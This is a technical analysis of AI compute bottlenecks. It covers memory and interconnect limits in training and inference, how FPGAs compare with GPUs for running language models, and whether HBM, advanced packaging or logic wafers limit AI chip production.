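Training needs far more memory per parameter than running a model. With Adam, the standard optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), each parameter needs about 16 bytes:

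- 2 bytes for the working copy of the parameter
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which indicates how to change it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that tiny changes don't get lost in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients

A trillion parameters therefore take up 16 TB, which fills 200 H100s before the developer has processed any text. The chips also need room for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. To save memory, developers often discard most of these and recalculate them when needed. This takes roughly one more forward pass, or two operations per parameter on top of the usual six, which increases the arithmetic by up to a third.

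Memory capacity sets a minimum number of chips, but a developer of a large model needs many more than that to finish on time. DeepSeek-V3 needed 10.7 TB of memory by the 16-byte rule, or 134 chips with 80 GB each. Its main training run would have taken over two years on 134 chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 and finished in under two months, with memory to spare for activations. So memory capacity rarely decides whether a company can train a leading model, though it can easily stop a small group that has time but only a few chips.

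In reinforcement learning, the limits of decode also apply to training, because the model has to generate its attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. Generation is therefore a quarter of the arithmetic, but it can take most of the time.

Suppose decode uses 2% of the chips' arithmetic, like the seven conversations on one H100, and the learning step uses 35%. Decode then takes 85% of the chip time, and overall utilization is about 7%. If decode uses 20%, as it has on large clusters, it takes 37% of the time and overall utilization is about 30%. These illustrations show why outside estimates of utilization in reinforcement learning vary so much.

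Unlike companies serving the public, developers have no users waiting, so they can run thousands of attempts together and accept a slow speed for each. But long attempts need large caches, which limits how many fit in memory. Some attempts also take much longer than others, so the batch shrinks as the short ones finish. Developers can start new attempts to fill the gaps, but the model's parameters may have changed by the time the slowest attempts finish.

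### When the links between chips are the limit

The roofline test also works for the connections between chips, with their bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. A server with eight H100s typically has a network connection of about 400 GB/s. Its processors can read from their own memory at a combined 26,800 GB/s, about 67 times as fast.

In the simplest way of dividing up training, every server works on its own share of the text and then combines its gradients with those of the other servers. This moves about 4 bytes per parameter out of each server and the same amount in. It can overlap with the backward pass, which takes four operations per parameter for every token. The two times are equal when each chip has

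989 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 400 GB/s ≈ 2,500 tokens

to process per step. With the batch of 2 million tokens from the earlier example, 128 chips have 16,000 tokens each, and the links can easily keep up. At about 800 chips the share falls to 2,500, and beyond that number the links set the pace. Chips that run below their rated speed put less strain on the links, so the true number is somewhat higher.

A developer with more chips can enlarge the batch, but past a certain size the extra text in each step improves the model less and less. The developer can instead divide the model among the chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results during the calculation. Mixture-of-experts models add more traffic, because every expert layer sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts and back. DeepSeek, whose H800s had slower links than ordinary H100s, limited each token to experts on at most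 four servers.

Links affect decode too, mainly through delay. Epoch AI's comparison with real speed tests implied a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, from communication, scheduling and uneven loads. A system with that delay can't give any one user more than 200 tokens a second, however fast its memory is.

### Memory in the world's supply of AI

Epoch AI measured memory bandwidth worldwide by multiplying the number of chips of each type shipped each quarter by that type's bandwidth. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, and the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. Epoch AI modeled the switch from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve and fitted it to six public clues, such as the chief executive's statement that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of this generation outside China by October 2025.

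The total was 68 to 75 million TB/s, growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, with a central estimate of 4.1. This range reflects only the uncertainty about which versions of each chip were sold, so the real uncertainty is larger. The total counts all chips shipped, including any that still lack electricity, but leaves out small makers such as Groq and Cerebras.

In the same comparison, Epoch AI estimated that arithmetic capacity grew 3.4-fold a year. Memory bandwidth has therefore been growing faster than arithmetic across the world's AI chips, which seems to contradict Ma and Patterson's warning that memory is falling behind. But their figures were for 64-bit arithmetic on single chips between 2012 and 2022. More recently, the H200 added bandwidth to the H100 without adding arithmetic, and the B200 has almost the same 8-bit ridge point as the H100.

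But the gap is still widening for 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI lists 720 quadrillion 4-bit FLOP/s for a rack of GB200s and 1,080 quadrillion for a rack of the newer GB300s, both with 576 TB/s of bandwidth. That raises the ridge point from 1,250 to 1,875.

Capacity to run agents has grown faster than either. By Li's figures, it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, which implies that each unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Li attributes the difference largely to newer chips and expects the pace to slow.

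Forkast, a trade news site, reports that racks of 72 GB300s ran roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, with each agent running at 20 tokens a second. A single chip of the GB300's generation has only about 2.4 times the 8-bit arithmetic of an H200 and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. The larger change is that a GB300 rack links 72 chips with a total of 20.7 TB of memory, while an H200 server links eight chips with 1.1 TB. A mixture-of-experts model can spread its experts across the rack and serve many more users at once. Support for 4-bit arithmetic and better software probably also helped.

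Nvidia's claims fit this explanation. The company reports up to 15 times the output per megawatt of an H200 server for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 0.8 TB and fits in an H200 server's memory, but Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 TB and does not fit. Nvidia's "up to" figures are best cases, but one would expect a jump like this when a model is too large for the older server's memory.

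The rapid growth may still be too slow to meet demand. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, or 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. It also estimated that programmers would use 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if all those who work with AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. The number of tokens processed worldwide was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold.

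Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for long-context work, and expects it to raise the price of large models. The demand side of this argument is weak, as the article acknowledges. Token counts mix small models with large ones, and a tenfold rise in tokens needs much less hardware if the tokens come from small models. On the supply side, the 3.4-fold growth rate assumes a fixed model running on one kind of rack, so it misses the gains from replacing older servers, which Li's 4.6 includes.

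A shortage would also not show that memory was the cause. In Epoch AI's estimates, prompts 16 times as long cut output 40-fold, and part of that fall comes from the arithmetic of prefill. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) project future capacity from shipments of HBM, so they treat memory as the limit on how many chips can be made rather than on how fast finished chips run.

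### Ways around the memory limit

Engineers have many ways to reduce the need for memory, which is the best reason to doubt that memory will remain the main limit. Most of these methods save memory by giving up something else.

Quantization, which means storing numbers less precisely, is the simplest. It gave the fivefold gain in the Llama example and reduced accuracy only slightly. But it can't be repeated many times, because a model already stored at 4 bits has little precision left to lose.

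Smaller caches have probably done more for long conversations. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed summary of each token. Its cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, compared with about 160 for Llama 3 70B at the same precision, even though Kimi has 14 times as many parameters. The method needs three to four times as much arithmetic to compare a new token with the earlier ones, but this is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

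Speculative decoding makes a similar exchange. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a fixed batch size but raises the output of the whole service only 1.6- to 2-fold, because it doesn't speed up prefill. Speculative decoding stops helping once arithmetic is the limit.

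Operators can also move data to cheaper memory. According to SemiAnalysis, they shift caches to ordinary server memory and solid-state drives because long conversations put so much pressure on HBM. This works well while an agent waits for a program to finish or a person to reply. A 128,000-token cache for Llama 3 70B is 43 GB, which takes about 0.7 seconds to reload over a typical 64 GB/s connection. Recalculating it on an H100 would take at least 20 seconds. But if the chip had to fetch the cache over that connection for every token, it would generate fewer than two tokens a second. Offloading therefore relieves a shortage of memory capacity but does little for a shortage of bandwidth.

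Skymizer's chip goes further and uses ordinary memory for everything. Yuan and Long estimate that a server with 16 of these chips gives two users of DeepSeek-R1 about 20 tokens a second each, at $12 per million tokens. That is cheaper than their eight-H100 server but over 40 times the cost on a large cluster. They accept that the design doesn't suit large operators or anyone who needs fast answers.

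Groq and Cerebras take the opposite approach and keep the model in SRAM, a fast kind of memory on the same silicon as the processor. Their ridge points of 9 and 6 mean that one or two users are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so these chips can answer a single user very quickly. But SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than the memory in HBM. A Groq chip holds 0.23 GB, and a Cerebras WSE-3, a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, holds 44 GB. Yuan and Long calculate that DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits would need about 1,700 Groq chips or nine Cerebras wafers just to store the parameters. Each user's cache takes up additional silicon.

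Since prefill and decode need such different hardware, operators can also give each its own machines. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues for mixed systems on the grounds that the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth and capacity varies widely with the agent's task, the model's design and how the operator runs it. Splitting the work requires sending the cache from one machine to the other, but for Kimi K2.6 and an 8,000-token prompt, the cache is only 280 megabytes.

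On December 1, 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a plan of this kind, which would use GB300s for prefill and Cerebras systems for decode. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that the companies have published no benchmarks, power figures or customers, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much the combination would gain over a rack of GB300s alone.

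## Judging what FPGAs can add

FPGAs offer another way around the memory limit. An FPGA whose circuits and memory are arranged for a single job, such as writing answers for one user, might do that job faster than a GPU or with less electricity.

### How an FPGA runs a model

The basic part of an FPGA is the lookup table, which can act as any small logic circuit. A table with three inputs stores eight bits, one for each combination of inputs. If those bits are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, the output is the last digit of the sum of three binary digits. A second table containing 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1 gives the digit to carry. Together the two tables make an adder, and a chain of these pairs adds longer numbers.

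Multiplication would use up a lot of lookup tables, so the manufacturer also builds in dedicated arithmetic blocks. AMD's *Alveo V80 Data Center Accelerator Cards Data Sheet* (2024) lists 2.6 million lookup tables and 10,848 arithmetic blocks for the V80, an FPGA card for data centers. Thousands of small memories are scattered among them and hold 94 MB in total. Because these memories can all work at the same time, AMD's *Versal HBM series product brief* lists a combined bandwidth of up to 93 TB/s for this family of chips, over a hundred times the 819 GB/s of the HBM beside the chip.

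To run a language model, a designer maps each layer onto these parts. A transformer layer first multiplies each token's numbers by three matrices of parameters, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and uses the resulting scores to blend their values. A feed-forward network then processes the result using larger matrix multiplications with a simple function in between. The arithmetic blocks do most of the multiplying, circuits made of lookup tables handle the simple functions, and the small memories hold the numbers that each circuit needs next.

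The parameters of a language model rarely fit in 94 MB, so the designer cuts the matrices into tiles. While the circuits work on one tile, the card loads the next from HBM. The designer can either give every step its own circuit and stream results from one to the next, or build one large multiplication circuit that every step uses in turn. Streaming avoids storing intermediate results, but the circuits for all the steps have to share the chip.

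Most designers now describe the circuit in a language like C++. One program translates this into a hardware description, and another assigns the design to physical blocks and determines how to wire them together, a stage called place and route.

### What reconfigurability costs

Signals in an FPGA travel through programmable switches, which slow them down. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports running a language model on a V80 FPGA at 250 MHz, and lists 1,065 MHz for Nvidia's A100 GPU and 1,700 MHz for AMD's MI210. Apex Compute, a chip company, sells an accelerator that runs at 333 MHz on an FPGA and projects that the same engine would run at 1,600 MHz as an ASIC.

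The switches also take up silicon that could have held arithmetic units. The V80 and the A100 are both made on 7-nanometer production lines, but AMD rates the V80's family at up to 75 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while the A100 can do 624 trillion. At 250 MHz, the V80's peak falls to 25 trillion. A slow clock can also reduce memory bandwidth. The circuit from He and colleagues reads model data through 32 channels, each delivering 256 bits per clock cycle, for a total of about 250 GB/s, less than a third of the card's rating.

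Engineering time is harder to measure. Patel and Singh list long place-and-route runs and the skill that hardware design requires among the main obstacles. They also argue that FPGAs suit a field where model designs keep changing. But somebody has to design each new circuit, while a GPU owner usually needs only new software. *Design and Evaluation of Energy-Efficient Whisper Dot-Product Kernel Offloading* (2026) notes that several FPGA systems for language models need re-engineering whenever the model's architecture changes.

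An FPGA product takes less time to develop than an ASIC, though. VentureBeat's *Positron believes it has found the secret to take on Nvidia* reports that the start-up Positron launched an FPGA server for language models 15 months after its founding, with $12.5 million in capital. AI may shorten the work further. FeSens has published *openTPU*, an accelerator "developed by AI", including its circuit description and compiler, that runs Qwen models on an FPGA card. If AI can do this routinely, engineering time will matter less, but FPGAs will still have slower clocks and lower density than ASICs.

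### Results against GPUs

Microsoft's Project Brainwave showed that FPGAs could run neural networks in a large commercial service with very little delay. It used Intel Stratix 10 FPGAs for Bing and the Azure cloud, and a compact number format in which a block of values shares one exponent. Newer GPUs support similar formats, so the format no longer gives FPGAs much of an advantage.

Later projects moved to language models. DFX spread GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, across four AMD Alveo U280 cards and produced about 120 tokens a second. FlightLLM ran Llama 2 7B for a single user and compared well with Nvidia's GPUs of the time. The table gives these results as Patel and Singh report them, together with those of He and colleagues:

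| Design | FPGA | Model | GPU baseline and release year | FPGA result relative to the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlightLLM | U280 | Llama 2 7B | Nvidia V100S, 2019 | 6.0 times the energy efficiency, 1.8 times the cost efficiency |
| FlightLLM | Versal VHK158 | Llama 2 7B | Nvidia A100, 2020 | 1.2 times the throughput |
| LUT-LLM | V80 | Qwen 3 1.7B | AMD MI210, 2022 | 3.29 times the speed, 6.60 times the energy efficiency |
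| LUT-LLM | V80 | Qwen 3 1.7B | Nvidia A100, 2020 | 1.10 to 1.46 times the speed, 3.05 to 5.94 times the energy efficiency |

Better GPU software has since reversed the FlightLLM comparison. In a later study, He and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on an A100, the same GPU model that FlightLLM had beaten, and raised its throughput 2.38-fold by using newer methods for attention and 4-bit or 8-bit storage. The GPU was then 2 to 6.37 times faster than the best earlier FPGA designs, including FlightLLM, and its energy efficiency was similar or better.

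Those designs were far behind in absolute speed. *SwiftKV* (2026) lists 55 tokens a second for FlightLLM on Llama 2 7B and 82 for its own design, both on cards with 460 GB/s of memory bandwidth. At 4 bits the model is about 3.4 GB, which such a card could read 137 times a second at best. An H100 could read it about 1,000 times a second.

### Replacing multiplication with lookups

He and his colleagues took a different approach. An FPGA has little capacity for arithmetic but plenty of fast memory spread across the chip, so their design looks up most of its answers instead of calculating them.

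The method begins by grouping numbers into pairs and replacing each pair with the nearest of a short list of representatives. In the paper's small example, the representatives for the input are (6, 2) and (4, 5), and one pair of parameters is (1, 3). Before the model runs, a computer multiplies the parameters by each representative and adds the results:

- 1 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 12
- 1 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 19

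The table stores 12 and 19. When the input (6, 3) arrives, the chip finds that (6, 2) is the nearer representative and reads 12 from the table. The exact answer is 1 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 15. The chip has replaced two multiplications with a search and one lookup, but its result is off by 3.

A separate table for every pair of parameters would take far too much memory, so the parameters get representatives too. In the example, the stored answer for the input (6, 2) and the parameters (2, 3) is 2 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 18. Every parameter pair that has (2, 3) as its representative can share this entry. The real design uses 64 representatives for inputs and 16 for parameters, so each table holds 1,024 answers. 512 pairs of parameters share each table.

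The paper's performance model shows why both kinds of grouping are necessary. For a small layer with 32 inputs and 512 outputs, grouping only the parameters takes 1,090 clock cycles, because the on-chip memories in the example can deliver only 16 numbers per cycle. Grouping only the inputs takes 8,256 cycles, nearly all of them spent loading tables, while grouping both takes 569 cycles.

Retraining the model to tolerate the approximation took about 10 hours on an A100. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, still fell noticeably, from 33.1% to 30.8%, but SpinQuant, a strong conventional method with 8-bit numbers, scored only 28.0%.

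### How much of the advantage would last

The GPUs in this comparison were old. The A100 came out four years before the V80's data sheet, and Nvidia has since released two generations of data-center GPUs. He and colleagues chose GPUs from similar production lines, which is a fair way to compare two kinds of chip design but doesn't establish which chip a buyer should choose in 2026. The largest speed advantage, 3.29 times, was over the MI210, which could not run the optimized low-precision software available for the A100.

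Model size matters even more than the age of the GPUs. By the paper's formula, the lookup tables and their indexes take up about 1.25 bytes per parameter, or 2.1 GB for Qwen 3 1.7B. The V80 must read nearly all of this for each token, and at 250 GB/s it can read it about 120 times a second. With 4-bit parameters, the A100 must read only 0.85 GB per token, which it could in theory do about 2,350 times a second. If the FPGA was 1.10 times faster, the A100 was running at about 5% of that limit.

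So the FPGA beat a GPU that spent most of its time on something other than reading parameters. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes one likely cause, the overhead of starting each small operation on a GPU. With a larger model, each operation takes longer, so this overhead takes up a smaller share of the time.

He and colleagues acknowledge this and project their results to a 32-billion-parameter model. They expect the FPGA to be 1.2 times as fast as an A100 with 8-bit parameters and 0.8 times as fast as one with 4-bit parameters. Even this projection looks too favorable to the FPGA. The tables for such a model would take up 40 GB, more than the V80's 32 GB, and reading them at 250 GB/s would allow about 6 tokens a second. An A100 using only 30% of its bandwidth would produce about 19 tokens a second with 8-bit parameters. A redesigned circuit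 that used all of the V80's rated bandwidth could roughly match that speed, if the card had enough memory.

The evidence for an energy advantage is stronger for a single user, because other projects have found it too. *Cruella* (2026) compared an FPGA card with Nvidia's A40, a GPU from 2020. The A40 was faster but drew 4.7 times as much power, so with 512 tokens of context it used 1.75 times as much energy per token. With 16,000 tokens, it used 1.18 times as much.

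Serving more users at once favors the GPU, because batching helps only until arithmetic becomes the limit. At its rated 75 trillion operations a second, the V80 has a ridge point of about 92 operations per byte, compared with 591 for an H100. With 8-bit parameters, the V80 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 46 simultaneous users, or about 15 at the 250 MHz that He and colleagues achieved. A GPU that serves dozens of people at once can therefore use less energy per token than an FPGA, even if it does worse in every single-user comparison.

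Other headline figures need similar checks. *SpeedLLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.8-fold speed-up, but the baseline is an unoptimized version of the same FPGA design, and the model has 15 million parameters. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) uses a much newer baseline, Nvidia's RTX 5090, and reports 643 tokens a second for the FPGA and 407 for the GPU. However, the FPGA used integers and the GPU used 32-bit numbers. The 32-bit setting was the GPU's fastest in the tests but not its most energy-efficient, so the ninefold energy advantage reported for the FPGA is too high. *FlexLLM* (2026) compares measured power for an A100 with a design tool's estimate for a V80.

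### How many cards would replace a GPU server

Data sheets are enough to show how many FPGA cards a large model would need. The number is the required amount of a resource divided by the amount on one card, rounded up.

According to AMD, a V80 has 32 GB of HBM, 819 GB/s of bandwidth and a maximum power of 190 watts. AMD's product page lists it at $9,495. Nvidia gives a maximum power of 700 watts for each H100 and advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, this figure assumes sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero, and the ordinary figure is half as large. A server with eight H100s therefore performs about 15,800 trillion operations a second and has 26.8 TB/s of bandwidth.

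| Requirement | V80 cards | Maximum power | List price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a 400 GB model | 13 | 2.5 kW | $123,000 |
| Match the server's memory bandwidth | 33 | 6.3 kW | $313,000 |
| Match its 8-bit arithmetic, at the V80's rated speed | 212 | 40 kW | $2.0 million |
| Match its 8-bit arithmetic, at the speed achieved at 250 MHz | 634 | 120 kW | $6.0 million |

A 400 GB model, about the size of DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits, would leave only 16 GB across 13 cards for the KV cache and everything else. Failing to halve Nvidia's arithmetic figure would give 423 cards instead of 212.

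The bandwidth row is the fairest comparison for decode with few users. The eight H100s draw at most 5.6 kW together, slightly less than the 33 V80s needed to match their bandwidth. So the energy savings with small models do not come from more efficient memory, and there is little reason to expect similar savings with large ones. For prefill or a busy service, the arithmetic rows apply, and FPGAs are far behind.

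These counts also assume that exchanging data between cards doesn't slow them down. Each V80 has four network ports that together carry roughly 100 GB/s in each direction, while Nvidia's links give each H100 about 450 GB/s. A model split across 33 cards would probably run well below the speed that their combined memory bandwidth would allow.

Positron's server is the nearest commercial test, but the figures for it all come from the company. Tom's Hardware's *Positron AI says its Atlas accelerator beats Nvidia H200 on inference* reports Positron's figure of 280 tokens a second per user for Llama 3.1 8B, within 2,000 watts. Positron also told VentureBeat that the server can hold models with up to half a trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size would need 250 GB. That would take up nearly all the memory of eight 32 GB accelerators and leave almost no room for caches.

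Positron's plans are more informative. Jon Peddie Research's *Positron jumps up to the big league investment circle* reports that the company raised $230 million to move from FPGAs to its own ASIC, and that it intends to keep developing products on FPGAs first. This makes sense if FPGAs help a company reach the market early but are too limited for large-scale service.

### Why training on FPGAs is rare

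Training needs a lot of floating-point arithmetic, which is the resource FPGAs have least of. At the V80 family's top rating of 17.5 trillion floating-point operations a second, one card would take about 1,300 years to train Llama 3 8B, compared with 23 years for an H100. Memory is also a problem, because at 16 bytes per parameter the V80's 32 GB could hold the training state for only 2 billion parameters, with no room for activations.

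Lookup tables like those of He and colleagues don't solve this, because they depend on fixed parameters and training changes the parameters at every step. The team did its own retraining on GPUs.

Few researchers have tried to train transformers on FPGAs. When Blankestijn and colleagues collected recent papers on transformers and FPGAs, a keyword filter for training removed only 12 of the remaining 108. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) presents what it calls the first FPGA accelerator for training transformers. Its models took up 36.7 to 93.5 MB at four bytes per parameter, so they had between 9 and 23 million parameters. The method stores each large matrix as a product of much smaller pieces, which let training run in less than 30 MB of on-chip memory. The accelerator used as little as a quarter of the energy that an Nvidia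 RTX 3090 used for the same compressed training.

That could be useful for a device that has to adapt to its user without sending data elsewhere. It is still far from training a leading model, which has tens of thousands of times as many parameters. *NeuronFabric* (2026) describes an even smaller system, with 334,000 parameters, that has so far trained only in software, not on an FPGA.

### Where FPGAs win

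FPGAs are clearly better when a small model must answer within microseconds. A GPU has to receive the data, start a series of operations and send back the result, and for a tiny model those steps take much longer than the arithmetic. An FPGA can take data straight from a sensor or network cable and pass it through a circuit that holds the entire model.

One use of FPGAs is in finance. To minimize delay, Sobakinskikh and Bilokon (2026), in *Optimizing Transformer Neural Network for Real-Time Outlier Detection on FPGAs*, put a small transformer that looks for errors in financial prices on an FPGA board. An FPGA's response time is also predictable, because a fixed circuit can take the same number of clock cycles for every input. A trading firm or a control system may care more about this predictability than about average speed. Jon Peddie Research reports that Jump Trading, a Positron customer,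 saw a third of the delay of GPU-based systems.

Particle physics has even tighter deadlines. Detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider observe collisions 40 million times a second and can't record them all, so FPGAs select which ones to keep within a few microseconds. *SCRAMJet* (2026) describes a transformer that classifies particle jets in less than one microsecond. The model in *Real-time event-level zero-shot learning at 150 ns* (2026) takes 147 nanoseconds and consists almost entirely of lookup tables, because its numbers average less than three bits each.

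The 147-nanosecond figure comes from a finished circuit layout, and the network has not yet been tested on real collision data. *Development of a real-time FPGA-based CNN trigger operating on full-granularity calorimeter images* (2026) reports a more complete test of a slower network, run on a physical board. Its image-recognition network took 3,586 cycles at 200 MHz, or 17.9 microseconds, and preparing the image brought the total to 20.7 microseconds.

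The same properties suit other equipment that must react quickly while using little power. AMD also markets the V80's chip family for aerospace and defense.

### FPGAs and the frontier of AI

None of these results shows FPGAs extending what the most capable general AI systems can do. The FPGA speeds reported above are all for language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Running a model on an FPGA can make it faster or cheaper, but its answers are at best as good as before. Peake's list of chip designs that have won real deployment in AI includes GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Cerebras and Groq, but no FPGAs.

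FPGAs could still contribute indirectly by assisting GPUs. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) uses an FPGA to find the relevant parts of a long text or a large store of documents, while a GPU does the heavy arithmetic. Energy use fell by a factor of 1.07 to 1.65 for most methods and 4.66 for one. Savings like these would let a developer run somewhat more AI on the same electricity, but so would any other specialized chip that did the same job.

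A forecaster estimating who will lead in general AI can therefore ignore FPGAs and lose very little accuracy. But any analysis of fast, specialized systems has to include them, because a transformer that answers in 147 nanoseconds can do jobs that no data center full of GPUs could do in time.

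## Finding the limit in chip manufacturing

Frontier AI uses almost no FPGAs, so its growth depends on how many GPUs, TPUs and similar chips the world's factories can make. Most of these chips need processor dies, HBM and advanced packaging, and the scarcest of the three determines how many chips can be finished.

### From wafer to finished chip

Nvidia's B300, a data-center GPU with 288 GB of memory, starts as a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimeters across. TSMC prints the processor circuits on it using a process from its 5-nanometer family, a generation of manufacturing technology that is older and less dense than the 3-nanometer generation. Epoch AI estimates that a 5-nanometer wafer costs about $17,500 and yields dozens of usable AI dies. Typically 50 to 85% of the dies on a wafer work. Large dies fail more often because each one has more room for a flaw.

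SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) out of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. They stack 8 or 12 DRAM dies on a base die and connect the layers with tiny vertical wires. TSMC then places the stacks beside the processor dies on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't provide enough connections between processor and memory. A few percent of packages fail, and each failure destroys good processor dies and memory.

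Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the designer sells the chip, and that packaging, which uses up the HBM, starts about 8 weeks before the sale. An HBM shortage in April would therefore reduce chip sales in June. Epoch AI used 16 weeks for logic in an earlier version, probably in part because it counted from fabrication rather than from the finished wafer.

Building new factories takes years. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, which should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona factory and is installing the machines, but doesn't expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027.

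### Converting chips into components

To find the bottleneck, Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced, what those chips used up, and how much of the world's supply that was. It worked out most of the chip numbers from company revenue and added chips that the designers had made but not yet sold. These include about 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in Nvidia's stock at the end of 2025, which hold enough HBM for 340,000 B300s. Three formulas convert chips into components:

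- logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)
- packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)
- HBM in dollars = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ share of packages that work

Epoch AI estimated the world's supply of logic from TSMC's published revenue for each process generation. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers at about $20,000 each, and $10.08 billion from the 5-nanometer family at about $17,500 each. That comes to 976,000 wafers, or 1.08 million worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. Epoch AI took packaging capacity from analysts' reports because TSMC doesn't publish it. It measured HBM in dollars so it could use the memory makers' revenue and Micron's estimates of the market.

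Suppose Nvidia wanted to make a million B300s in that quarter. For a rough estimate, we can assume in round numbers that each wafer holds enough dies for 30 chips and 70% of the dies work, that each packaging wafer holds 16 packages and 95% of them work, and that HBM costs $14 per GB.

| Component | Needed for a million B300s | World supply, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share | Chips possible with the whole supply |
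|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 50,000 wafers | 1.08 million wafers | 5% | 22 million |
| Packaging | 66,000 wafers | About 200,000 wafers | 33% | 3.0 million |
| HBM | $4.2 billion | $11.2 billion | 38% | 2.6 million |

HBM would run out first, closely followed by packaging, while there would be enough logic for eight times as many chips.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 have the same pattern. The four designers used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM had been the main bottlenecks.

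Its later data explorer revised the shares to about 90% of HBM, 87% of packaging and 10% of logic. The changes are small, but the HBM estimate is sensitive to timing. The four designers used $31.5 billion of HBM, 90% of a $35 billion market. The earlier version shifted the year back eight weeks to allow for manufacturing time, which shrank the market to $31.6 billion. The same $31.5 billion would have been nearly 100% of that. Epoch AI also quotes separate estimates by the market research firm TrendForce that add up to 95%.

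### Whether a high share means a bottleneck

The share of supply that AI chip designers use doesn't show whether supply is short. Hardly anyone else needs this kind of packaging, so these designers would use nearly all of what TSMC sold even if half its packaging lines stood idle. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers used only 64% of the world's HBM, but much of the rest wasn't spare, because Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export rules took effect. Epoch AI warns that whatever it can't assign to the four designers may be other companies' purchases, idle capacity or errors in the estimates.

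The argument for a bottleneck therefore depends on what AI companies could buy by paying more. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use most of the advanced logic wafers, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers together. An AI company can outbid a phone maker for those wafers because logic makes up only about 13% of an AI chip's component cost, so paying double for it would raise the total by about 13%. The four designers already had nearly all the HBM. One could outbid another for it, but the world would not get more AI chips until the memory makers expanded production.

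That is convincing over a few months. It is weaker over a year or two, because HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, and AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for them much as they can for logic. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM took 18% of the three big makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, and will take 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% a year later. The 18% share is not far from AI's share of advanced logic, while the 90% figure comes from treating HBM as a market of its own.

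Raising HBM's share of the wafers from 22% to 30% would by itself increase HBM output by about a third. But memory makers shift wafers only if it pays. HBM prices are set in annual contracts, while ordinary DRAM prices have risen every quarter. TrendForce calculates that since the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of server memory modules has earned more than a wafer of HBM. Part of the HBM shortage in 2026 was therefore due to prices rather than a lack of factories. SK Hynix said in October that it had agreed with its main customers on volumes and prices for 2027 and expected the gap in profitability to narrow considerably.

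Buyers' behavior is better evidence of a bottleneck than their market share. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Nvidia has considered putting less memory on its next chips. Companies rarely take such steps over a component they can easily buy.

### How the limit moved

The tightest component changed within about a year:

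| Quarter | Four designers' share of packaging | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging was the first limit. At the end of 2023, TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month, and AI chip designers took up almost all the capacity it added in 2024. By the end of 2025, its capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, almost double that of a year earlier, and the shortage had eased, though unevenly. In mid-2025, unused stock of the simpler version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging built up, while the version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, stayed scarce.

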